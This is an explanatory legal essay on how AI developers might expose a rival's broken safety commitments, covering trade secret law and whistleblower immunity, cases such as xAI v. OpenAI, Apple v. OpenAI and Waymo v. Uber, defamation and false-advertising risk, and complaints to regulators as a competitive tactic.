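Proving that a company trained on the answers would normally require its training data, which only that company has. A Chinese developer has little reason to open its files to an examiner if the result could be American sanctions. Anthropic could avoid needing those files by planting unusual but harmless facts in its answers to suspicious accounts and giving the examiner a sealed list of them. If a competitor's next model reproduced those facts, and they had appeared nowhere else, anyone could verify the copying by questioning the model. According to Zhang and Goldstein, a similar test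 worked in 2024, when people checked whether a model called Llama3-V derived from a Chinese one, MiniCPM, by asking it to read rare inscriptions on ancient oracle bones.

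## Leaking to a competitor: trade secret law and xAI v. OpenAI

An insider with the right file could settle many of these disputes. Training logs would show how Huawei made Pangu, and xAI's test records would show what testing it did before releasing Grok 4. An employee who wants to expose a broken safety commitment might think first of giving the file to a competitor, whose staff would understand it and be eager to use it. Under American law, both the employee and the competitor may then face a lawsuit, whereas an employee who reports to a public official in confidence is generally immune from trade secret claims.

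### What the Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids

Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016 so that companies could sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court. Most states have similar laws. A company that sues must first show that it had a trade secret. Nearly any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including source code, test methods and plans. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

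The company then has to show misappropriation, which means wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using the secret. Acquiring it is enough if the recipient knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery, breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one. Disclosing or using the secret without the owner's consent is unlawful if the person knew or should have known that it came from someone with a duty to protect it. Employees usually have such a duty under their contracts. Independent research and taking apart a product to see how it works are legal.

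A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret, pay for the owner's losses and hand over its unjust gains. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. It can also be a crime. The criminal provision, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers anyone who knowingly "receives, buys, or possesses" a stolen secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. An individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and a company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater.

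A skipped safety test is less clearly a trade secret. The company could argue that the information has value because competitors could use it to win customers. The insider could reply that the law protects know-how, not a company's interest in avoiding embarrassment. The documents that prove the omission are more likely to qualify. A test plan or an internal email about a release may describe how the model works, what dangerous things it can do and how testers got it to do them, all of which would be useful to a rival. An insider can reduce the risk by reporting that the test was skipped without giving technical details, but that makes the claim harder to check, and a confidentiality agreement may still cover the fact that the test was skipped.

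### The immunity for reporting

The Act also shields individuals from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to an attorney or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which the public can't read. The protection extends to contractors and consultants. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and if they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they failed to notify.

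A disclosure to a competitor falls outside this immunity. A competitor is not an official, and a leak to one is unlikely to be made solely to report a violation. An insider could claim that the rival was merely passing the file on, since the Act allows disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly". An insider might also try the rival's lawyers, since the Act doesn't specify whose attorney may receive the secret. Neither argument looks safe, because a rival that reads the file before forwarding it has its own use for it, and its lawyers work for a client that wants to know what is inside. Even if a court accepted one of these arguments, the immunity covers an "individual", so it would not protect the rival company.

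The immunity has other limits that matter for AI. It requires a suspected violation of law, so an employee whose company broke a voluntary promise may not qualify. SB 53 has narrowed this gap in California by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. The immunity does not cover reports to foreign officials, including those at the EU's AI Office, or to private verification bodies, although a body that passed reports on to the government might qualify as an indirect route. It does not excuse an employee who breaks into files. It also bars only trade secret claims, so a company could still sue for breach of contract, though courts often refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from reporting crimes.

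Few courts have applied the provision. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes the first successful use, in Pennsylvania in March 2018. A dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the employer countersued, partly because she had disclosed company secrets to her lawyer. The court found the immunity covered that disclosure. In an earlier Massachusetts case, an insurance company's employee took documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the company's claim because nobody had yet established what the documents contained or what the employee meant to do with them. An insider may therefore have to go through part of a lawsuit before the immunity helps.

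### One skipped test and three recipients

Suppose a large developer's framework requires it to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. An engineer in California has internal emails proving that the company released a model without running the test.

If she sends the emails in confidence to the state's attorney general, the immunity should protect her, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. State law also bars the company from punishing her for the report. The officials who receive the emails are not liable under the Act either, since it does not prohibit otherwise lawful government activity. They can subpoena the originals, so they don't have to rely on her copies.

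If the engineer sends the emails to a journalist, she loses the immunity. The company can sue her for disclosing its secrets and breaking her contract, and California's whistleblower laws probably won't protect her from being fired. The journalist is much better protected. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court sided with a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. The court did not decide whether the same reasoning applies to trade secrets. But in 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from publishing Ford's internal documents, even though Ford probably had a good trade secret claim, because the order would have restrained speech before publication. A journalist who had paid the engineer to take the emails would have less protection.

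A rival is the riskiest recipient for both sides. The engineer has no immunity, and if she wanted money or a job in return, prosecutors might take an interest. The rival knows where she works and therefore has reason to know that she is breaking a duty. Receiving the emails may count as misappropriation even if the rival never uses them, and if it asked for them, it may also have induced the breach. It could argue that warning the public is protected speech, but a court would probably be less sympathetic to a competitor than to a newspaper. (What the rival then says in public can bring separate claims, such as defamation.)

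If the emails arrive unsolicited, the rival can reduce its legal risk by having an outside lawyer secure them before its engineers read them. Otherwise, the company can later allege that any similar feature in the rival's models came from the emails.

### The European exception

European law depends less on who receives the information. Under Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, a court must reject a trade secret claim if the defendant revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Another exception covers freedom of expression, including press freedom. The engineer could therefore give her emails to a journalist and still have a defence. She might not have to show that the company broke a law, since breaking a voluntary promise could count as misconduct. Protection against dismissal has stricter conditions, because the EU's separate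 whistleblower directive generally protects people who go public only if they reported to an authority first.

Article 5 could also protect a disclosure to a rival. But if the company sued the rival, the rival would have to persuade a court that it had acted for the public, which would be difficult if it had kept the technical parts or quoted the emails in a sales pitch. The European rule is broader than the American one but harder to rely on, because an insider finds out only afterwards whether a judge accepts her reasons, whereas under the American rule she knows in advance whom she can safely approach.

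### xAI v. OpenAI

Rivals more often acquire each other's secrets, or are accused of it, when they hire each other's staff. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had intended to join OpenAI, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about Grok. On 24 September it sued OpenAI as well. It alleged a "deeply troubling pattern" of hiring xAI's employees to get its source code and its methods for launching data centres, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2025).

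Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in a complaint are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a violation. Lin found that they did not. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her order, in which she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

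Eight departures to one competitor are unsurprising when a few companies compete for the same researchers in a state that lets people change jobs freely, though they may look suspicious. If some of the eight took files, those employees would have misappropriated them. To hold OpenAI responsible, xAI had to connect it to the misappropriation, for example by showing that OpenAI had encouraged the employees to take the files or had knowingly received them. The litigator Sarah Tishler said in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit* that hiring from a competitor "is not the same as stealing trade secrets" from it, and that xAI had to show OpenAI had received and used the secrets. Her standard is slightly stricter than the Act's, under which knowingly receiving the secrets can be enough, but xAI had not plausibly alleged either.

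Lin gave xAI until 17 March to file a better complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" its former employees. Lin refused, saying xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The new complaint focused on Li. xAI alleged that OpenAI had induced him to reveal secrets while recruiting him, and pointed out that OpenAI had asked about his past projects and considered where he would fit best. Lin called these steps "routine" and dismissed the case on 15 June, this time without letting xAI try again. She reasoned that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI had also failed to show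 that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI is appealing.

Lin's ruling does not establish that none of xAI's secrets reached OpenAI. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI received would be in OpenAI's systems, and xAI could not demand it without first alleging enough facts to avoid dismissal. This requirement protects companies from rivals who sue in the hope of finding evidence, but it also makes some real thefts very hard to prove. Even with access to those systems, xAI might have failed. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out how difficult it would be to show that a particular stolen file had influenced a frontier model.

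A developer that solicited proof of a rival's broken safety commitment would create the kind of evidence that xAI lacked. Under Lin's ruling, an employer can lawfully ask a job candidate what she worked on, but asking her to bring the test report means asking her to break a duty, and the message would be an obvious exhibit. Lin did not have to consider cases in between, such as an interviewer asking whether the candidate's team skipped a test. That question has little to do with the candidate's skills, so an employer would find it harder to defend as routine, even if she answered from memory and took no files.

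### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI has got further than xAI's did. Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware affiliate io Products and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*. One of the two now runs OpenAI's hardware work. The case is about consumer devices, not AI models. Apple alleges that OpenAI extracted confidential information about designs, manufacturing and suppliers from people who had worked for Apple.

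Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, made the same distinction as Lin when the suit began. He told Reuters in *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is not illegal in California, but that it would be "a problem for OpenAI" if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. In its statement *Apple is getting this wrong*, OpenAI says it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. It has also accused Apple of treating ordinary job interviews as theft, a defence much like the one that worked against xAI.

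It has worked less well so far in Apple's case against OpenAI. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). But he called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI didn't have "400 bad apples", only a few, and offered to limit the inspections to them. OpenAI then pledged not to use the disputed information. In a statement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *OpenAI Countersues Apple*, Apple has since said that OpenAI is already under an order to stop. Both can be true if the court turned the pledge into an order.

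On 27 November OpenAI countersued and withdrew its request to dismiss Apple's case, without giving a reason. OpenAI alleges that an employee who spent six months there and then returned to Apple kept documents about a prototype and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff "at Apple's request", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*. When OpenAI first raised this in October, Apple said it had found no evidence. OpenAI also accuses Apple of threatening suppliers, and claims one of them moved OpenAI's production to a night shift. The trial is due in July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

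Neither company has proved its accusations. Apple may have had a stronger start because it accused OpenAI's hardware chief, whose conduct a court can attribute to OpenAI much more easily than that of an engineer OpenAI was still recruiting. In its counterclaim, OpenAI likewise tries to implicate Apple itself by alleging that Apple requested the presentation and that its senior staff saw it. A developer whose executives requested a rival's safety records would be vulnerable in the same way.

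### The Jacobs letter

In *Waymo v. Uber*, an insider's allegations helped a rival even though he had not sent them to it. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken about 14,000 confidential files before founding a start-up that Uber later bought. (Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file, and President Trump pardoned him the following year.)

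In May 2017 a lawyer for Richard Jacobs, who had just left Uber's security department, sent the company a 37-page letter. The letter accused an Uber team of stealing trade secrets from competitors, including Waymo, and of using disappearing messages and untraceable devices to hide this. Uber later agreed to pay Jacobs $4.5 million, partly for helping it investigate his claims, and to pay his lawyer $3 million.

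Uber did not give the letter to Waymo. Federal prosecutors learned of it during a separate investigation and told the judge, William Alsup, in late November, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start. Alsup was furious with Uber's lawyers and postponed the trial by two months so Waymo could look into the claims.

When Jacobs testified, he withdrew the claim that mattered most to Waymo, saying he did not believe the team had stolen its trade secrets and had not had time to review his lawyer's letter carefully. He stood by his account of the disappearing messages, which other Uber employees confirmed using. Uber's new chief executive had already told staff to stop using such apps for work. Its new chief lawyer also told employees to end any surveillance of individuals, which suggests that the letter's claims about surveillance had some basis. Uber said it had not substantiated everything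 in the letter, or any of the claims about Waymo. In 2021 the New York Times reported that Jacobs had also retracted accusations of illegal conduct against several former colleagues, whose careers had suffered in the meantime.

The letter came from a lawyer seeking a settlement, which may explain some of this. A lawyer in that position has good reason to include the most alarming version of every claim. Uber was also fighting Waymo in court at the time, so an allegation about Waymo was worth more than one about an obscure competitor. But the letter also contained accurate information that Uber had kept from the court, and a judge who ignored the letter because Jacobs wanted money would have missed it.

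The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million. The letter gave Waymo more time and damaged Uber's credibility, but it's hard to know how much it added to the settlement, since Waymo already had strong evidence about Levandowski's files.

### Sending the insider to an authority

Waymo could use the Jacobs letter openly because the letter had come through prosecutors and a judge. An AI developer approached by a competitor's employee can try for a similar result by declining the files and suggesting that she consult her own lawyer about reporting to the attorney general, since the immunity covers disclosures to a lawyer for that purpose. It should not pay her, promise her a job or tell her which documents to collect. If the developer has independent reasons to suspect a breach, it can file a complaint based on public information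 and suggest which records investigators should request.

If a developer takes the files instead, its own conduct may become the scandal, as happened to the McLaren racing team in 2007 after Ferrari's documents reached one of its staff. But the safer course has drawbacks too. The developer gives up control over the timing, can't publish the most damaging extract, and may never learn whether anyone acted on the report. California's attorney general, for example, would not confirm whether his office was looking into The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI. Some of these drawbacks benefit everyone else, since an official can obtain the whole record and hear the accused company's answer before anything becomes public. If officials don't act on good reports, however, insiders will have more reason to take their files elsewhere.

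The advice is also less useful when a developer has broken a promise that no law required it to keep. The immunity may not cover even a conversation with the insider's own lawyer, and there may be no authority with the power to act. The insider could still describe the problem to her lawyer in general terms, without the documents, and ask whether breaking the promise violated some other law, such as the ban on deceiving consumers. If it did, she would have a suspected violation to report.

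## What a developer risks in court by accusing a rival publicly

A developer can be sued for what it says publicly about a rival, even if it never touches the rival's files. Suppose a frontier developer in California believes that a competitor trained its latest model without safeguards required by the competitor's own framework. The developer could name the rival on its company blog and state the accusation as fact. One of its executives could write on X, "I don't trust their testing". Or its sales staff could send customers a document calling the rival's model unsafe. All three express much the same suspicion, but the sales document is the legally riskiest and the executive's post is close to safe.

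### What the rival would have to prove

The rival could bring three main claims under American law. Defamation concerns harm to a company's reputation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, the rival would have to show that the accuser told someone else something false and damaging, presented it as fact, was at fault and caused harm. Commercial disparagement, also called trade libel or injurious falsehood, concerns lost sales. False advertising, under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, covers what companies tell buyers about their own or anyone else's products.

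| Claim | Statement | Accuser's state of mind | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement of fact that damages the rival's reputation | Actual malice if the rival is a public figure, usually negligence if not | Damage to reputation, which courts sometimes presume |
| Commercial disparagement | A false statement of fact about the rival's products or business | Usually knowledge that it was false, or recklessness | Financial loss that the rival can prove |
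| False advertising | A false or misleading statement of fact in commercial promotion, important enough to influence buyers | None required | Actual or likely injury to sales or business reputation |

"Actual malice" means that the accuser knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true, whether or not they acted out of spite. The Supreme Court introduced the rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect criticism of public officials, and later extended it to public figures. A frontier developer that publishes safety frameworks and lobbies on AI laws almost certainly counts as a public figure, at least on the subject of AI safety.

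The Supreme Court settled who can sue for false advertising in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). Lexmark made printers and cartridges, and Static Control made chips for companies that refurbished the cartridges. Static Control alleged that Lexmark had told those companies that Static Control's chips were illegal. The two firms did not compete directly, but a unanimous court let Static Control sue. A plaintiff needs "an injury to a commercial interest in sales or business reputation" that the false statement directly caused (quoted in Tushnet's *We all stand*, 2014). The accused AI developer would easily qualify. A start-up selling products built on its model might also qualify if the sales document drove customers away. The customers could not sue under this law.

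### The blog post

The rival would have to prove that the blog post was false in more than a minor detail. This could be difficult if the framework was ambiguous about which safeguards it required, as OpenAI said its own was in its dispute with The Midas Project. In *Time v. Pape* (1971), the Supreme Court held that choosing one reasonable reading of an ambiguous document is not actual malice.

An accuser's wish to hurt a competitor doesn't by itself prove actual malice. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a newspaper that had accused a candidate for judge of dirty tricks while competing with another local paper. The Court ruled that the paper's motives were not enough to make it liable, but upheld the verdict against it because its staff had not interviewed a key witness or listened to a recording that might have disproved the story. Under this standard,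 an accuser isn't liable for an honest or even careless mistake, but it can be liable if it deliberately avoids learning the truth.

A recent case about online advertising is the closest match to the blog post. DoubleVerify helps advertisers avoid paying for ads shown to bots. Its competitor Adalytics published a long technical report that found ads from DoubleVerify's customers had reached bots. DoubleVerify sued, arguing that Adalytics had ignored a second stage of its service, which removes such views from customers' bills or flags them for a refund. It also alleged that at least 62 of the report's 115 screenshots had no apparent connection to DoubleVerify. In April 2026 a federal court in Maryland let most of the case continue (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*).

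Most of the statements DoubleVerify complained about were literally true, so its defamation claim depended on the implication that customers were paying for the bot views. Adalytics had warned readers not to assume that any vendor was at fault, but the court found this warning too general because it did not disclaim that implication. On actual malice, the court noted that Adalytics claimed expertise in the subject and that DoubleVerify had published an article defending itself two months earlier. Adalytics had also sent a draft to journalists without asking DoubleVerify for comment. The court found these allegations adequate, though not "overly compelling". Adalytics may still win, because the court had to assume at this stage that DoubleVerify's allegations were true.

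The court also allowed the false advertising claim, although the report did not promote any product. Adalytics had written on its website that it released such work partly to "attract new clientele". This should worry AI developers, whose blogs mix safety research with product launches. If a court treated the accusation as advertising, the rival would not need to show actual malice. The developer could reply that whether AI companies keep their safety promises is a matter of public debate, and that the First Amendment protects such speech much more than advertising. That defense would be weaker if the post ended by inviting readers to try the developer's own model.

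For disparagement, the rival would also need to prove a financial loss. DoubleVerify has met this requirement so far by alleging that it spent money countering the report. An AI developer that paid its engineers to rebut an accusation could presumably do the same.

### The executive's post

An executive who says "I don't trust their testing" is describing his own state of mind, which the rival would struggle to disprove. American law protects opinions of this kind. But the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that adding "in my opinion" to an accusation does not protect it if it implies facts that someone could prove false. "I don't trust their testing, and you wouldn't either if you'd heard what I have" implies that the executive knows something damaging. He is safer if he gives accurate reasons, for example that the rival has published no test results, because readers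 can then judge the opinion for themselves.

The researchers Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks both criticised xAI in July 2025. Barak called it "unclear if any safety training was done", which fairly described what outsiders knew. Marks came closer to stating a fact when he wrote "xAI does not" about testing models and writing down the results. In court, xAI would still have had to show that Marks doubted this claim when he wrote it, and he had a visible reason to believe it because xAI had published nothing.

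A personal post that promotes no product is also unlikely to count as advertising. Elon Musk came closer to advertising in January 2026 when he wrote, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT", above a post blaming the chatbot for nine deaths, according to NDTV's *Don't Let Your Loved Ones Use It*. His post was closer because he sells a competing chatbot and was addressing people who might use either. Sam Altman replied on X, calling the cases "tragic and complicated" and criticising Musk's companies.

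### The sales document

The sales document is plainly commercial promotion, so the developer would probably have to defend it without the actual malice rule. It could argue that "unsafe" is only an opinion, since no agreed measure of AI safety exists. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023), a dispute between two security companies. It held that a security company's description of a competitor's program as "malicious" and a "threat" is more a statement of fact than an opinion, partly because customers rely on the company's expertise. Customers could rely on a frontier developer's judgement of another company's model in the same way.

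If the statement is literally false, the court can presume that it deceived customers, so the rival doesn't need a survey to prove deception. The rival can also ask the court to halt the sales campaign before trial, as Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) notes. If the rival wins, the court can award it up to three times its losses.

The developer would be safer reporting a specific test and its result. In April 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to stop Johnson & Johnson from advertising a study in which patients on its prostate cancer drug had roughly half the risk of death of those on Bayer's. Bayer had alleged severe flaws in the study, but Tushnet's *Bayer can’t enjoin J&J’s cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes* (2026) reports that a dispute about methods was not enough to block the ads. AI developers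 constantly disagree about test methods, so this ruling would help a company that described its test accurately. Microsoft used the safer wording when it warned that, in its own evaluations, Grok 4 was "less aligned" than other models in its catalogue.

A developer also takes a legal risk when it circulates someone else's research. In 2024 a Massachusetts court ruled that a medical device company was not expressing protected opinion when it sent a scientific study to prospective customers (Tushnet, *republishing scientific study to prospective customers isn’t protected opinion*, 2024). A developer that attached a watchdog's report to a sales pitch could face the same problem, even if the watchdog could publish the report without legal risk.

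### Repeating an insider's claim

If the developer's only source is an anonymous employee of the rival, attributing the accusation to "a source inside the company" gives little protection, because American law generally treats someone who repeats a defamatory claim as if they had made it. The source matters mainly as evidence of what the developer believed. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court gave a story based wholly on an unverified anonymous phone call as an example of possible recklessness. A developer that knew who the insider was, saw supporting documents and asked the rival for its side would be in a much stronger position. It would not have to accept the rival's denial, since most accused companies deny wrongdoing, but it would be unwise to ignore a denial that came with evidence.

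A developer that obtained a rival's internal documents to check an insider's story might have to produce them to defend itself in court, and the rival could then sue over the trade secrets in them. The rival would also demand the insider's name. California protects journalists from having to reveal their sources, but an AI company that publishes an accusation on its blog may not qualify. A judge could allow only the rival's outside lawyers to see the name, which would reduce the risk to the insider but not remove it.

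The law protects an executive far more if he simply reposts the insider's claim on X. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields users as well as platforms from liability for what someone else wrote online. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. The executive is still liable for any comment he adds. An executive with millions of followers can therefore spread an accusation with less legal risk than a developer that investigates it and publishes the findings.

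### Complaints to officials and early dismissal

The developer could avoid most of this risk by taking the same accusation to a court or a regulator. In California, an absolute privilege covers statements in lawsuits and most complaints that ask officials to act, so the rival can't sue for defamation even if the accuser was malicious. Knowingly lying to federal officials can still be a crime, and antitrust law has its own rules about abusive petitions. The privilege probably covers OpenAI's April 2026 letter asking two attorneys general to investigate Musk. It doesn't cover everything a company then tells the public about its complaint, although accurate press reports of official proceedings have separate protection.

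California and most other states also have laws against suits meant to silence speech, known as anti-SLAPP laws. California's law lets a defendant ask the court early on to throw out a suit over speech on a public issue. Evidence gathering normally stops while the judge decides whether the plaintiff has a realistic chance of winning. If the judge throws out the suit, the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. The executive's post should qualify, and the blog post probably would.

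The state's anti-SLAPP law would not protect the sales document, because it has an exception for factual claims a company makes to potential customers about a competitor's products. In 2019, the state's supreme court similarly refused to let DoubleVerify use the law to defend confidential reports it had sold to advertisers about a video company's websites. State anti-SLAPP laws also don't apply to false advertising claims under the federal Lanham Act.

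### The English test

Under England's Defamation Act 2013, a company must show that a statement caused, or is likely to cause, "serious financial loss". The Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that claimants must prove a statement's actual effect, not just that the words sound damaging. An AI developer whose revenue kept growing after the accusation might struggle to prove serious financial loss, unless it could point to a cancelled contract or a lost investor. An executive named in the accusation who sued would only have to show serious harm to his reputation.

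A company that passes this test has a stronger position in England than it would in America. The accuser has to prove that the accusation is substantially true, whereas an American public figure has to prove that it is false. England has no actual malice rule, though the accuser can argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. English law therefore blocks more lawsuits over harmless accusations, but makes it riskier to publish a true accusation that the accuser can't prove.

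English libel law matters most to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. English courts can hear a case against a defendant based abroad only if England is clearly the best place for it, and American courts won't enforce foreign libel judgments that don't meet First Amendment standards.

### Suits between AI developers

No frontier developer appears to have sued another for defamation, disparagement or false advertising in 2025 or 2026. They have sued each other on other grounds, and xAI's antitrust claims against OpenAI were still pending in September 2026 (Constantin, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, 2026). But they have also made public attacks that could have prompted such suits. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers by name of working to "illicitly extract" results from its models (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek,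 MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). The same month it ran a Super Bowl commercial mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT (Cravath, *AI Industry Developments Newsletter*, 2026).

The closest case involved two smaller companies that sell AI tools to doctors. OpenEvidence sued Doximity in June 2025, alleging that people had posed as doctors to steal its trade secrets. Doximity denied this and sued in return, accusing OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims and spreading misinformation to harm Doximity and poach its staff (Van Alstin, *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*). That November, two of OpenEvidence's rivals told a judge it was using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation" (Manganis, *Medical AI Co. Accused Of 'Smear Campaign' Against Rivals*, 2025). The companies settled in October 2026, so no court will decide which of these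 accusations were false (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

A frontier developer that sues over the claim that it skipped required safeguards has to let its accuser's lawyers examine its training and testing records. An innocent company might choose not to sue because those records contain trade secrets or would reveal something unrelated but embarrassing. Its failure to sue is therefore weak evidence that the accusation is true.

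### Falsehoods and true warnings

These rules probably deter deliberate lies about a rival's model, especially in sales material. They discourage careless accusations much less, since a public figure can rarely prove that its accuser had serious doubts. They can also be harder on a well-informed accuser. In the Adalytics case, the company's expertise counted against it because it made ignorance less believable. A frontier developer understands a rival's safety tests better than almost anyone, so it would find it equally hard to claim ignorance.

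A developer whose warning is true and backed by good evidence can still spend years and millions of dollars defending itself in court. Large developers can afford this, but small watchdogs often can't. The Midas Project could not buy insurance after its dispute with OpenAI. Anti-SLAPP laws help such groups, but a sensible lawyer will still advise a client whose only source is nervous to say less.

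A developer worried about being sued will usually keep its public accusations vague. "I don't trust their testing" is legally much safer than "they released this model without running the biological weapons test", but it gives investigators nothing to check. A developer with a specific accusation and incomplete proof has good legal reasons to take it to a regulator instead, where a developer with a false accusation would also be safest from a defamation suit.

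## Complaints to regulators as a competitive weapon: the drug industry's petitions

A company that accuses a rival before a regulator runs little risk of defamation liability, and American antitrust law protects it almost as well. The complaint can also benefit the company even if the regulator rejects it, because the rival may lose months of sales during the review. The best evidence comes from the American drug industry, where makers of brand-name drugs have often petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against cheaper copies. In 2007 Congress tried to filter out petitions meant mainly to cause delay, with mixed results.

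### Why a losing complaint can pay

Suppose an AI developer expects to lose $10 million of profit a month once a rival launches a new model. It spends $2 million on a complaint alleging that the rival skipped a safety test. The regulator delays the launch for three months while it investigates, then finds nothing wrong. The delay has saved the developer $30 million, leaving it $28 million better off. Even with only a one in ten chance of that delay, the complaint would have been worth $3 million on average, which is more than it cost.

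This calculation holds even if the regulator is certain to reject the complaint, but it depends heavily on how long the regulator takes to decide. If the regulator had dismissed the complaint after a week, the developer would have saved about $2.3 million, barely more than it spent.

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. A company that raises its rival's costs doesn't need to lose money first, and it can profit while the rival stays in business. A rival with higher costs produces less, which lets the company charge more or sell more. The strategy can also cost little, as in the paper's example of a compulsory product standard that shuts out rivals at almost no cost to the company behind it.

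They modelled a dominant company facing many small competitors. When the competitors' costs rise, they supply less and the market price goes up. The strategy is sure to pay if the price rises by more than the dominant company's own average cost, which happens when

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)

Here ΔMC is the increase in the competitors' cost of producing one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant company's average cost. σ is the dominant company's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers' demand and the competitors' output respond to price. With a market share of 60%, an ε of 1 and an εₛ of 2.5, the right-hand side equals 2. A rule that added $4 a unit to the competitors' costs and $1 to the dominant company's would raise the price by about $2, so the dominant company would gain. If the rule cost the dominant company $3 a unit, it would no longer be certain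 to gain.

Legal fees don't fit this model well. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which depend on how much a company produces. A rival that pays its lawyers $5 million to answer a complaint can still serve its next customer as cheaply as before, so it has little reason to raise its prices. The expense helps the accuser mainly if the rival is small enough to give up. Delaying a large competitor is usually worth much more to the accuser than adding to its legal fees.

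### What antitrust law allows

In the early 1950s, a group of railroads hired a public relations firm to turn the public and state officials against long-distance trucking. The firm published much of its material under the names of apparently independent people and groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law and lost in the Supreme Court. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Court held that companies may ask the government for a law that hurts their competitors, even if that is their only aim. It disapproved of the railroads' deception but did not think it made the campaign an antitrust violation. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that the protection also covers efforts to influence public officials, and lawyers now call it the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. It reflects the constitutional right to petition the government and officials'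 need for information from people with something at stake.

The doctrine doesn't protect a sham petition, which is a meritless complaint or lawsuit brought to hurt a competitor through the process itself. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), smaller trucking companies alleged that their larger competitors had agreed to oppose their applications for operating rights regardless of the merits. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It accepted that companies have a right to use agencies and courts, but said that "a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims" could show that they were abusing that right.

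The Court set a stricter test for a single lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). Film studios had sued a hotel that rented videodiscs to its guests, claiming that this infringed their copyright. The studios lost, and the hotel argued that their suit had been a sham. The Court laid down two requirements:

1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
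2. The company must have been trying to hurt its competitor through the process of suing and not through the result.

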